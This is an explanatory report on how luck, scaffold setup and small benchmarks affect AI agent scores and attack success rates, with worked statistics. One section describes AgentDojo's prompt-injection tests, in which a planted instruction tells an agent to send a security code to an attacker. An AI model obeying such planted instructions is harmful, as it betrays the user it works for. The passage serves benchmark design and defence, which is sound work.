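# Agent benchmark differences and noise: what independent reruns found, and which safety differences between model releases hold up

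## How agents are scored and what an audit checks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for each, and usually report one percentage per agent. Part of the gap between two agents' percentages can be luck, because an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next, and part can come from how each team set up its test. So readers may be wrong to treat the whole gap as a difference in skill or safety. An audit tries to find out how much of the gap remains after accounting for luck and setup.

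### The model and its scaffold

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold sets the model's prompts, its tools and the order in which things happen. It also parses the model's text into actions, executes them and returns the results to the model. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent results from 30 benchmarks, defines an agent as the pair of model and scaffold.

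*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the scaffold's work into three procedures. The first builds the context, which is everything the model can read at a given step. The second carries out the action the model chose and updates the state of the environment (files, messages, remaining budget). The cycle repeats until the third procedure stops it. The paper's formal description treats both the model's response and the environment's reply as random draws from probability distributions.

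The difference between a chatbot and an agent is a matter of degree. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note that a thermostat would count as an agent under the traditional definition. They treat language-model systems as more or less "agentic" depending on factors such as how much supervision they need and whether the model's output determines which step the system takes next.

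Many papers call the scaffold a harness. This can be confusing because software testers had long used the word for the code that runs their tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an agent harness, and uses "evaluation harness" for the system that assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

An agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that choices about context, retries and stopping all affect the score, but that scores are usually published under the model's name alone.

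### A coding task and a prompt-injection task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 coding tasks built from bug reports and feature requests ("issues") in 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's complete code. If the issue is that a date function crashes on 29 February, a typical agent searches for the function, opens the file, writes a short script that triggers the crash, edits the code, runs the script again and stops. It submits a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.

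The grader then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. Most of the others check that the rest of the project still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that repairs the date function but breaks something unrelated scores zero, the same as no patch. Many comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks.

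Safety benchmarks for agents work similarly, but add an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart, so the agent may obey the hidden instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this by pairing an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. In one example, set in a simulated office, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the data contains a planted instruction to send a Facebook security code to the attacker's address. Afterward, one piece of code checks whether the agent answered the user correctly, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met. *AgentDojo* avoids using a second language model as the judge because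 an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The office environment has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal gives 240 test cases. The three other environments (a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency) bring the total to 629 cases, built from only 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals.

Some benchmarks run several checks per task, so their designers must choose how to combine the results. Krsteski and colleagues distinguish all-pass scoring, where one failed check means the attempt fails, from threshold scoring, where an attempt succeeds if it passes a set share of the checks. An agent that passes three of four checks fails under all-pass scoring but succeeds under a 70% threshold.

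### From attempts to a score

A run is one complete pass of an agent over the tasks in a benchmark, or over the single task in a study that has only one. If the agent solves task *i* in one attempt with probability p_i, then pass@1, the most common score, is the average of p_i over all tasks.

Nobody can observe p_i directly. A single run gives a one or a zero for each task, and the share of ones is the estimate of pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers use only a single run. With *m* runs, of which c_i succeed on task *i*, the estimate is the average of c_i/m across tasks, which equals the mean score of the *m* runs.

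Two further measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which for a single task equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it from earlier work on code generation in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and it suits cases where a test can identify a working attempt. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which for a single task equals p^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because an airline's booking agent has to get the same request right for every customer.

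The benchmark score is again the average over tasks, and the averaging matters more than it seems to. Suppose agent A solves each task on half of its attempts, while agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| pass^3 | 12.5% | 50% |

Agents A and B have the same pass@1 score. In Anthropic's guide, pass@k approaches 100% by ten attempts while pass^k falls to zero. This is true of Agent A but not of Agent B. Real agents lie between the two.

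Say an agent solves a task in 7 runs out of 10, and *k* is 3. Putting 0.7 into the formulas gives 97.3% for pass@3 and 34.3% for pass^3. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased for pass@k, and it is also biased for pass^k. Both formulas are curved, so errors in the 0.7 do not cancel out on average. Chen and colleagues count subsets of the runs instead. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten, one contains no successes and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 119/120, or 99.2%, for pass@3 and 35/120, or 29.2%, for pass^3. In general, for *c* successes in *m* runs, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), and Yao and colleagues give C(c, k)/C(m, k) for pass^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*.

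A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the agent can solve some tasks but does not solve them consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training.

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants. In AgentDojo, the attempts are the 629 cases. A lower ASR is better, but an agent that can't complete the user's task may score low because it can't complete the attacker's either. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, and the share of cases in which it solves the user's task under attack without harmful side effects.

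ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection works, which is pass@k applied to the attacker's tries instead of the agent's. An attack that works 2% of the time on a given case has about a 64% chance of working at least once in fifty independent tries.

### How people use the scores

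Leaderboards rank agents by score, and the top agent counts as the state of the art. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a two-percentage-point lead is a difference of ten tasks.

A typical research paper runs an existing agent and a modified one on the same benchmark, reports that the modified one scored, say, three points higher, and credits the modification. This causal claim holds only if the gap is real and comes from the new method rather than from something else, such as a larger number of retries.

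The report that a developer publishes with a new model, called the system card, often compares the model's attack success rates with those of its predecessor. Readers take a lower rate to mean that the new model is safer.

Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers want a table to show which change to a model improved its accuracy, while companies choosing an agent for a product want the same table to show what that accuracy costs.

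Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, had trouble with such comparisons earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed that changing only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or the codebase could alter results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) urged researchers to report intervals instead of single scores from a handful of runs. "A single lucky seed is not evidence" is now textbook advice (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

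### Four kinds of audit

Researchers disagree on what to call different ways of checking other people's results. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes one camp that uses "reproducibility" for regenerating results with the original code and "replicability" for finding them again with new data, and another that swaps the two. It is safer to go by what the auditor does than by the term used. In a hypothetical example, a paper's agent solves 43% of a benchmark with a new planning step and 40% without it.

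An auditor can rerun the same agent by taking both versions as released and running each again, preferably many times, with the same model, settings and tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' study is of this kind. Desai and colleagues argue that a rerun by outsiders adds nothing material to the original team's own repetition unless the outsiders also check that the code does what the paper describes. This seems too harsh for agents. When the score itself varies by chance, a rerun without that check is still the most direct test of whether the three points were luck. However, it will not expose a bug, because it uses the same faulty code.

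To reimplement the agent, an auditor writes new code for the planning step from the paper's description. If the new version shows the same gain, the idea probably caused it, rather than some unreported detail of the original code. If it doesn't, the claim may be wrong, or the auditor may have missed something the paper left out. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes such work as labour-intensive and highly understudied.

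Reanalysing published results is much cheaper because it requires no agent runs. The auditor takes the recorded outcome of every task and computes something the original authors did not, such as an error bar or the score under another scoring rule. Krsteski and colleagues apply a different scoring rule to the stored results in their collection. Dreber and Johannesson (2023) call this kind of check "robustness reproducibility" in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*. It depends on authors releasing results task by task, and if each agent tried each task only once, reanalysis cannot show how much of the outcome on a given task was chance.

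Finally, an auditor can rerun many agents under one setup, with the same tasks, limits and grading code for all, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) does. This keeps differences in setup from being mistaken for differences in skill. But a shared setup may suit some models better than others, so the ranking may not hold under a different one.

### What can happen to a reported gain

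An audit that does not fully confirm a gain can have one of three outcomes. The examples are invented, and each assumes that the auditor ran both agents many times and computed a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

- It shrinks. A paper reports a rise from 40% to 46%.
  On rerunning, the averages are 41% and 43%, with an interval for the gain of 1 to 3 points.

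- It reverses. A new agent beats an old one by 52% to 49%.
  On rerunning, the old one wins by 51% to 49%, with an interval for its lead of 1 to 3 points.

- It cannot be told from zero. A new model's attack success rate is 6%, against 8% for its predecessor.
  On rerunning, the drop is again 2 points, but the interval runs from a drop of 5 points to a rise of 1.

Dreber and Johannesson propose two indicators that together distinguish these cases. The relative effect size is the new effect divided by the original one. It is one third in the first example, minus two thirds in the second and exactly one in the last. The other indicator is whether the new effect is statistically significant in the original direction, which is true only in the first example.

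The last example is the easiest to misread because, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. The new model may well be two or four points safer, and the test may have been too small to detect the difference.

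## Why identical runs of one agent give different scores

When two runs of the same agent score differently, the difference usually starts with something small, such as one word of the model's text or one slow tool response, which then affects every later step.

### Where the first difference comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z_i/T) and uses them to draw the next token at random. Raising T, the temperature, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. If "search" has a probability of 55% and "check" has 45%, two runs that have matched so far will choose different tokens at this step about half the time.

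As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, so at temperature 0 the software takes that token. The same prompt would then always produce the same text if the scores were identical in every run, but they vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model needs billions of operations for each token and does many of them in parallel. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that both the chip's scheduling of this parallel work and the number of other requests in the same batch vary. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

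The environment an agent runs in can also differ between runs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) found several examples in the logs of agents that build websites. An agent that contacts a web server before it has finished starting gets an error, and may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. The scaffold cuts off commands after 60 seconds, so a slow step can finish in one run and fail in the next. The order in which the computer lists files can also change, which can lead the agent to edit a different file first.

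Grading also adds variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) marked any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow connection could make an agent fail a query it would otherwise have answered correctly. They also used a language model to judge the answers. They expected its judgments to vary little but did not measure this.

### How one token changes the outcome

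A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, every later token is based on different text. In a chatbot this may only change the phrasing, but in an agent it can also change a command, and therefore the result that the model receives next.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, which splits long lists into pages in the web framework Django. Two runs of the same agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched inside a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

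The two runs diverged before either had called a tool, so tool timing can't explain the difference. The likely cause is small differences in the model's arithmetic. The case is weaker evidence that the wording decided the outcome. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the success rates.

Identical runs typically diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in the study, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. Both fall within the first 1% of the full record of a run. This measure counts any difference in wording, including harmless rephrasing, so it doesn't show when the agent's plans diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect, but their experiment did not vary task length.

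### How much scores vary on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The scaffolds were nano-agent, a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one used to train DeepSWE-preview. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over ten runs, both in percentage points.

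| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a similar result from Shen and colleagues (2026), who found a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark while training coding agents for *SERA*.

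Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. In four of the six pairs the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0, and in the other two it was the same. This doesn't establish that temperature 0 makes scores less repeatable, because a standard deviation computed from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Pooled over the six pairs, the standard deviation was 1.5 points at temperature 0 and 1.2 at the recommended temperatures, a gap that chance could easily produce. Temperature 0 did lower DeepSWE-preview's mean score, by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other.

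The study's headline figure is the range between an agent's best and worst runs, which was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Ranges are easy to misread because they grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 2.3 for five, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Multiplying the study's smallest and largest standard deviations by 3.1, the figure for ten runs, gives 2.2 and 5.6 points, close to the ranges it reports. A team that ran the same agents a hundred times would report much wider ranges even though the scores were no more random. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is the fairer measure. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average.

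An agent's total score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore had mixed results on 37.4% of the tasks and failed the other 47.1% every time. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27.1% of the tasks with mixed results.

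### Which tasks account for the variation

If an agent solves task *i* with probability p_i, and the *N* tasks in a run succeed or fail independently of each other, then the standard deviation of the run's score is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N.

A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the variance of its score, while a task it solves half the time adds the most. If the agent solved each of the 500 tasks half the time, the standard deviation of its score would be 2.2 points. The agents in the table stay below that because there are many tasks they always solve or always fail.

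The formula also explains why some benchmarks are noisier than others. A mix of tasks that gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark would give 3.6 points on one with 89 tasks, the size of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. A high average score also limits the noise. If an agent averages 90% on 500 tasks, its standard deviation cannot exceed 1.3 points. These figures assume that task results are independent, so a server failure that ruins many tasks at once could make scores vary more.

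Yang and colleagues ran the same coding agent twice at temperature 0, once with help from their system, WatchPoint, and once without. WatchPoint inspects the web page the agent built and reports what is wrong, but only after a first attempt has failed, so first attempts should have had the same results in both runs. But on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

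The overall first-attempt score fell only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4%, because most of the flips cancelled out. The 11.5% flip rate understates the instability, since the agent failed most tasks in both runs. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed about half in only one run.

This comparison is flawed, however, because an agent that fails a task twice cannot continue that project. Web-Bench has 50 projects of 20 tasks each, so when WatchPoint rescues a task, the agent gets first attempts at later tasks it would not otherwise have reached. Only the projects where WatchPoint was switched off give a clean comparison. Those projects also had large swings, and on one of them the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to zero. The stopping rule also makes Web-Bench noisier than most benchmarks, because an unlucky failure at task 3 prevents the agent from attempting the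 remaining 17 tasks.

Yang and colleagues attribute the variation to the tools rather than the model's choice of tokens. Their logs show that timing mattered in some cases, but they ran no experiment that held the tools fixed while the model varied. In the Django example, the runs diverged before the first tool call, so differences can also start with the model.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran a coding assistant through the same test five times. The test has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 cases. The assistant passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 cases, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, because they expected it to be inconsistent, so a very strong or very weak agent would probably have mixed results on fewer than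 half the cases.

They nevertheless report a standard deviation of only 0.94 on their 100-point quality index. The index is steady partly because it averages six measures, five of which are ratings by a language model. The sixth, the pass rate on the automatic checks, accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. Applying the formula above to the counts for the 32 cases gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for this pass rate alone. A composite score can therefore look reliable even when the part that measures whether the agent did the job varies a lot.

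Mustahsan and colleagues propose summarising all this in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which researchers in psychology and medicine use to judge how reliable a measurement is:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the tasks' average results differ. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much results on the same task differ from run to run, averaged over the tasks. The ICC is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run, and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success.

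They ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 public questions in GAIA, which tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty. The last column of the table is calculated from the ICC and between-task variance they report.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
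| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.043 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest questions because its ICC is twice as high. But the last column shows that GPT-5's results on a given Level 3 question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed nearly all of these questions nearly every time, so its results varied little from run to run or from question to question. Its ICC was still low because the ICC is a ratio of these two kinds of variation.

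A score is noisy because an agent's results on the same task vary between runs. With *n* tasks and *T* runs, this within-task variance, σ_w², adds σ_w²/(nT) to the variance of the average score. Mustahsan and colleagues give this term and a separate one, σ_b²/n, for the chance selection of tasks in the benchmark.

They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, but their own data show that this rule is too strict. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o, both with web search, on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%, although GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). After 64 runs, run-to-run variation adds only about half a point of standard deviation to GPT-5's average, which is too little to explain its 14-point lead on those 50 questions.

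The ICC also comes out too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.428 after two runs and 0.304 after 64. The formula treats all variation in the tasks' average scores as differences in difficulty, but after two runs much of that variation is still due to chance.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on GAIA and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. For each task, they took p̂, the share of the five runs that succeeded, and computed (2p̂ − 1)². This equals 1 if all five runs agree and 0.04 if they split three to two. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. An earlier preprint misstated this calculation, and the conference version corrects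 it.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they try. In line with this, agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

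A simpler explanation may be that small models look consistent because they fail reliably. The consistency measure, (2p̂ − 1)², equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it is within-task variance on another scale, and an agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops even though it has become more useful.

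This also makes the measure depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts must have a consistency of at least 0.64, while one that succeeds on 50% can score near zero. High accuracy should therefore raise consistency, which makes it more notable that the newer models were not reliably more consistent.

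Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but users can't change it on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. This difference in settings probably matters little, because temperature 0 did not reduce variation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. A bigger limitation is that Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given different results.

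### When the training is repeated too

All of these studies tested the same trained model again and again. That is enough to compare two particular models. It is not enough to show that a training method works, because training is also partly random. A team that trains a model twice with the same method ends up with two somewhat different models. If each trained model goes through *m* test runs, the variance of its average score is

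σ_train² + σ_eval²/m,

where σ_train² comes from the training and σ_eval² from the test runs. More test runs shrink the second term but leave the first as it was. Only training the model again can show how large the first term is.

Few teams can afford that. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) came close, with three reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same small model and used the same training tasks. The team saved the models at different points in training and used a different learning rate (the size of each training update) in one run, so the runs were not exact repeats. The three models' average scores were within 1.6 points of each other on the project's core benchmarks and within 2.0 points on five benchmarks the team had set aside during development.

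To see how much of the 2.0-point spread among the three models came from test noise, the team tested one of them twice. Its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks. An 11-point change on one of the five benchmarks moves the average by 2.2 points, so noise alone could account for the whole spread.

Training may also have contributed to the differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the three models scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The largest gap is about two and a half times the uncertainty from testing. But this is one gap picked out of several, and the model with the lowest score was also saved at a different point in training. Three runs are too few to separate the effects of training from those of testing.

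Raoof and colleagues got scores about two points apart from nearly the same training method, and they judge their results against that spread. Reinforcement learning raised their model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 5.4 points, well outside the spread. A two-point gain from a new training method, measured on a single trained model, would be no larger than the spread.

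## When a difference between two agents is within noise

A difference between two agents is within noise if it is too small to distinguish from zero given the relevant sources of variation. The usual test compares the difference, d, with its standard error, SE, which is the standard deviation of d across many repeats of the whole comparison. The difference is within noise if |d| is below 1.96 × SE, or equivalently if the 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, includes zero. If two agents are equally good, |d| will still exceed this threshold 5% of the time.

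Repeating the comparison can mean running the same agents again, picking new tasks as well, or even retraining the models, and each addition makes d vary more. A difference can therefore be larger than the noise from rerunning the agents but within the noise once the tasks also change.

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a rise from 31% to 33%, with one run per agent, could be luck. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, that rise would mean solving 165 tasks instead of 155.

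### The standard error of one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. A score p from one run on N tasks then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 2.07 points for agent A and 2.10 for agent B.

This error combines the between-task variance, σ_b², which enters through the choice of tasks, and the within-task variance, σ_w², which enters through run-to-run luck. With n runs of N tasks, the variance of the score is

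(σ_b² + σ_w²/n) / N.

If agent A has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, then σ_w² is 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. σ_b² is 0.10, so the two variances are about equal. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of adding tasks and runs.

| Tasks and runs | Run-to-run part | Task-sampling part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run | 1.50 | 1.42 | 2.07 |
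| 500 tasks, 4 runs | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Four runs of 500 tasks and one run of 2,000 tasks both take 2,000 attempts, but the larger benchmark gives a more precise score. Adding tasks reduces the error from both task selection and run-to-run variation, while repeating runs reduces only the error from run-to-run variation. However, most teams can pay for more runs but cannot write 1,500 more tasks.

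Treating repeated attempts as new tasks gives the wrong standard error. For ten runs of 500 tasks, the correct standard error is 0.47 points if only those 500 tasks matter and 1.50 points if they represent a larger population. Putting all 5,000 attempts into the simple formula gives 0.65 points instead.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. On a set of true-or-false questions, for example, the model's chance of a correct answer might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If temperature 0 removes all randomness, the model will always give its more likely answer, so it will get each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but averaging over runs can no longer reduce any of it.

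These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, reply to Miller that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall. The method fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For an agent that solves 20 tasks out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For agent A's 155 out of 500, it is almost the same as the normal interval, so the choice matters mainly for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%, such as low attack success rates.

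### Three questions with different error bars

A reader who sees 31% against 33% could be asking any of three things.

| Question | What could have come out differently | Standard error of the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is B better on these 500 tasks? | The runs | 2.1 |
| Is B better on tasks like these? | The runs and the choice of tasks | 2.9, if unpaired |
| Is B's training method better? | The runs, the tasks and the training | Unknown from one trained model each |

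If only these 500 tasks matter, and both agents' scores vary equally, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) argues that this calculation is right only when people care about the specific questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of famous open problems.

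Most people want to know how an agent would do on tasks they have not yet given it. The benchmark's tasks then count as a sample, so the unpaired standard error is √(2.07² + 2.10²), or 2.9 points, and the interval widens to between −3.8 and 7.8. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across a broader population of similar ones, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

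It isn't obvious which tasks count as "like these". The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so if we want to know how an agent would do on bugs in other projects, the sample is closer to 12 independent observations than to 500. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tasks from each project and ρ is the correlation between results from the same project.

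Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used the results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much noisier scores become when tasks share a source. The typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. The standard deviation of a score was 7.1 points on 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points on 20 tasks from each of two projects. The effect was far larger for maths problems made from templates. With 100 problems, the standard deviation was 2.7 points if each came from a different template and 9.2 points if ten came from each of ten templates.

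Even a correlation of 0.034 increases the standard error noticeably when each project supplies many tasks. If the 12 projects were equally large, with about 42 tasks each, the design effect would be 2.4 and the standard error of a score would be about 1.5 times as large. The projects are very unequal (only three have 40 tasks or more), which makes the correction larger. Much of this added error should cancel in the difference between two agents if both do worse on the same projects.

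Differences between subjects do not always cancel when two models answer the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Grouping the questions by subject changed little for most pairs. But one model led the next by 6.6 points mainly because of a few subjects, and grouping raised the number of questions needed to establish that lead from 432 to 13,621.

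Judging B's *training method* is even harder, because retraining also adds variation. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than testing noise alone would explain, so changing the seed had produced models that differed in ability.

Methods that change the scaffold also give different results each time. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports 27 independent attempts to have a language model improve its own scaffold over two revisions. The gain from the original scaffold to the final one had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across attempts, compared with 4.0 points between repeated runs of a single scaffold. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 6.4 points. If all the scaffolds were equally variable from run to run, unlimited reruns of each scaffold would lower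 this detectable gain only to about 5.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between attempts, which only more attempts at the whole method would reduce.

### Comparing agents task by task

The 2.9-point figure is calculated as if the two agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, but both attempted the same 500. A paired comparison uses only the discordant tasks, those that exactly one agent solved, because the others don't show which agent is better. If B alone solved b tasks and A alone solved c, then B's lead is (b − c)/N, where N is the total number of tasks. McNemar's test divides b − c by √(b + c) to get a z-score, the number of standard errors between the observed gap and zero.

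The same scores of 31% and 33% are compatible with very different results.

| | Both solve | Only B | Only A | Neither | z | Standard error | 95% interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that disagree often | 95 | 70 | 60 | 275 | 0.88 | 2.3 | −2.5 to 6.5 |
| Agents that rarely disagree | 150 | 15 | 5 | 330 | 2.24 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 3.7 |

B leads by ten tasks in both rows. If the agents were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. A 70 to 60 split is unremarkable in 130 tosses, but 20 tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. So a reader who knows only the two percentages cannot tell whether the difference is significant.

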